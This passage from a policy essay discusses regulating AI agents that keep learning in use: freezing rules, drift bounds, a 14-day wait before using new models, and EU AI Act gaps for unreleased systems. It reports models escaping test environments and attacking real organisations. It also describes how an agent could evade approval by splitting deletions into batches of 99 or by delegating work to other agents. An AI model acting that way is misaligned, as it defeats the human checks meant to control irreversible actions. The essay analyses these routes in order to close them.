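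Staff could also read the agent's new notes. A month of corrections might produce only a few dozen, and an experienced clerk would probably question the one about names and postcodes. But Zhao and colleagues found that individually harmless notes can together make an agent less safe. If the agent learns through its weights, there are no notes to read.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests looking inside the model for the features, or patterns of activity, that produce safe behaviour. If researchers had identified 50 features that make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those 50 after every batch of updates instead of trying thousands of requests. They might see a feature weaken before the model's answers changed. The early warning that Wang and colleagues saw in their model's activations offers some support for this. But current methods describe a model that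 isn't changing. Nobody has mature tools for following a model's features as it learns, and nobody has identified a feature for respecting court orders.

Failing a quicker check is a good reason to reject a snapshot early, but a firm shouldn't approve one just because it passes. In the driving study by Li and colleagues, several planners that scored better on the quick test drove worse in simulation.

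### Four proposals for systems that keep changing

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also makes four proposals for regulating systems that learn in use, and acknowledges that none is fully developed. One is a drift bound, under which a system must stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested or be evaluated again. The share of decisions that differ is a better measure of this distance than the size of the weight changes, but an average can hide the cases that matter most. A version that differs on only 1 record in 10,000 may differ on the records that a court has protected. A drift bound would be useful for deciding when the learning copy needs attention, but it is too weak a basis for authorising a deletion.

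Mandatory logs of what a system has learned would help staff find the cause of a mistake, as they did with the note about duplicates. Tracing a mistake to one example is much harder when the learning is in the weights. But if the firm erases a customer's record for privacy reasons, the details may survive in a log of the corrections staff made to it.

The initiative also proposes separating the parts of a system that learn from the stable parts, which would hold its safe behaviour. Nobody can yet do this reliably inside a single neural network, but engineers can do it with separate programs, such as the gateway and the two copies. This is the most useful of the four proposals for the office agent.

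Under continuous certification, regulators would monitor a system's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. This might suit a dosing system that hundreds of hospitals use, but no regulator could watch every office agent. A regulator who sees a wrong deletion as it happens is also too late to stop it, unless the system has to wait for permission. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators may prefer to control how developers allow their models to change. Under a freezing rule, regulators could instead leave the learning copy alone and certify only the copy that acts.

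### Anthropic's 14-day wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones, according to the central passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic will apply a 14-day wait to its own research and may lengthen it.

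Like a freezing rule, this wait keeps a new model from an especially consequential use for a time, but it ends on a set date regardless of what anyone has learned by then. Its main purpose is to slow AI development. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. The wait's value as a safety check depends on the testing done during it. At 14,400 trials a day, two weeks would allow about 200,000 trials. If none failed, that would show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 67,000.

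Such a rule would be difficult to apply to a model that learns continually. If the 14 days restarted with every update, a model that changed every five hours would never complete the wait. If they restarted only after a significant gain in capability, the model could avoid further waits by improving in small steps. In estimates for the longer waiting period, Lifland generously assumes that it applies to every incremental improvement. A freezing rule avoids the problem by requiring a fixed copy for the restricted action, so the wait applies to a version that has stopped changing.

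### Systems that nobody has released

A rule that applied only once a product was on sale would not have covered the agent ROME, or the security tests in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google has disclosed a similar case, in which one of its Gemini models got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

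The EU's AI Act may have this gap. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". That phrase seems to refer to planned trials, so it may not cover an agent that escapes from a test network, even though the agent has reached the real world. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes real-world testing as temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities, but nobody planned or approved the attack on Hugging Face.

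*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes a reading that would narrow the gap. The Act would apply once a company began using a system internally, unless the company had developed and deployed it solely for scientific research. Testing before internal use would remain outside the Act. Whether the Act applied to OpenAI's internal research model could then largely depend on whether the company was already using the model for other work when it escaped. Pistillo describes the Act's application to internal use as an open question.

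The European Commission takes a broader view, telling Soares that companies' duties for each of the most advanced models apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that there is no clear consensus about models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment a product enters the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

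The Commission may soon test its interpretation. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it has asked developers of the most advanced models about their security, including whether the models run in environments they can't break out of. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies to its October requests. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January and said the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption.

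Some US state laws reach further back into development. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that California's SB 53 counts retraining towards the computing power that brings a model under the law, and that developing a model can trigger an Illinois act. Counting retraining closes only part of the gap that Wilf-Townsend identified, because a model can change a great deal with very little computing power, as Qi and colleagues showed. According to the commentary, the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment, and the laws regulate development indirectly, through risk assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits. A system that updated itself every five hours would go through about 1,750 versions between audits.

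Amodei's proposed federal legislation would require a risk assessment whenever a company began training a new frontier model or using one internally. A model that kept learning after that might never count as new again. Lawmakers could close this loophole by requiring another assessment before a changed version received or kept the power to take irreversible actions.

A freezing rule should apply to any system that can affect the real world, released or not. Developers can't freeze a model during training, so until they have a version to test, they would have to keep it in an environment where it can't take irreversible actions.

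### Ways around the rule, and what it costs

A firm could freeze its agent's weights but let the agent keep learning through what the firm calls "memory", "personalisation" or "configuration". The rule should therefore define a new version by its behaviour. An agent is a new version, and needs a new approval, if something it saved today could change how it treats the same record tomorrow. The only exception would be an updated fact, such as a new court order.

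An agent could also get around the rule by splitting an action into smaller ones. If only deletions of 100 records or more need approval, it can delete 99 at a time. Several agents could share the work, or the learning copy could write a clean-up program for an employee to install. The gateway should count all the information that leaves the database in a month, whichever agent or program removes it.

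The rule also gives firms a reason to keep an old acting copy too long, because testing a new version costs money and the old one still matches its fingerprint. The old version should have to pass a test on recent records, with the same pass mark as a new version, to have its approval renewed.

The number of trials needed depends heavily on how much the acting copies differ. If a supplier sells the agent to 1,000 firms and each acting copy has its own memory, each copy needs its own 3,000 trials, which makes three million for every round of approvals. If the acting copies are identical and read only simple facts about each firm, such as which records are under court order, one set of 3,000 trials could serve them all, as long as it covered the kinds of records those firms keep. What the agent learned at each firm would stay in that firm's learning copy, where it would still affect which records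 the agent suggested.

For a small firm with its own agent, testing may take more time than it saves. At 30 seconds per record, a clerk could check 400 suggested deletions a month in a little over three hours. Confirming the right answers for 3,000 test records would take 25 hours at the same speed. The firm would do better to let the agent suggest deletions and have the clerk make them.
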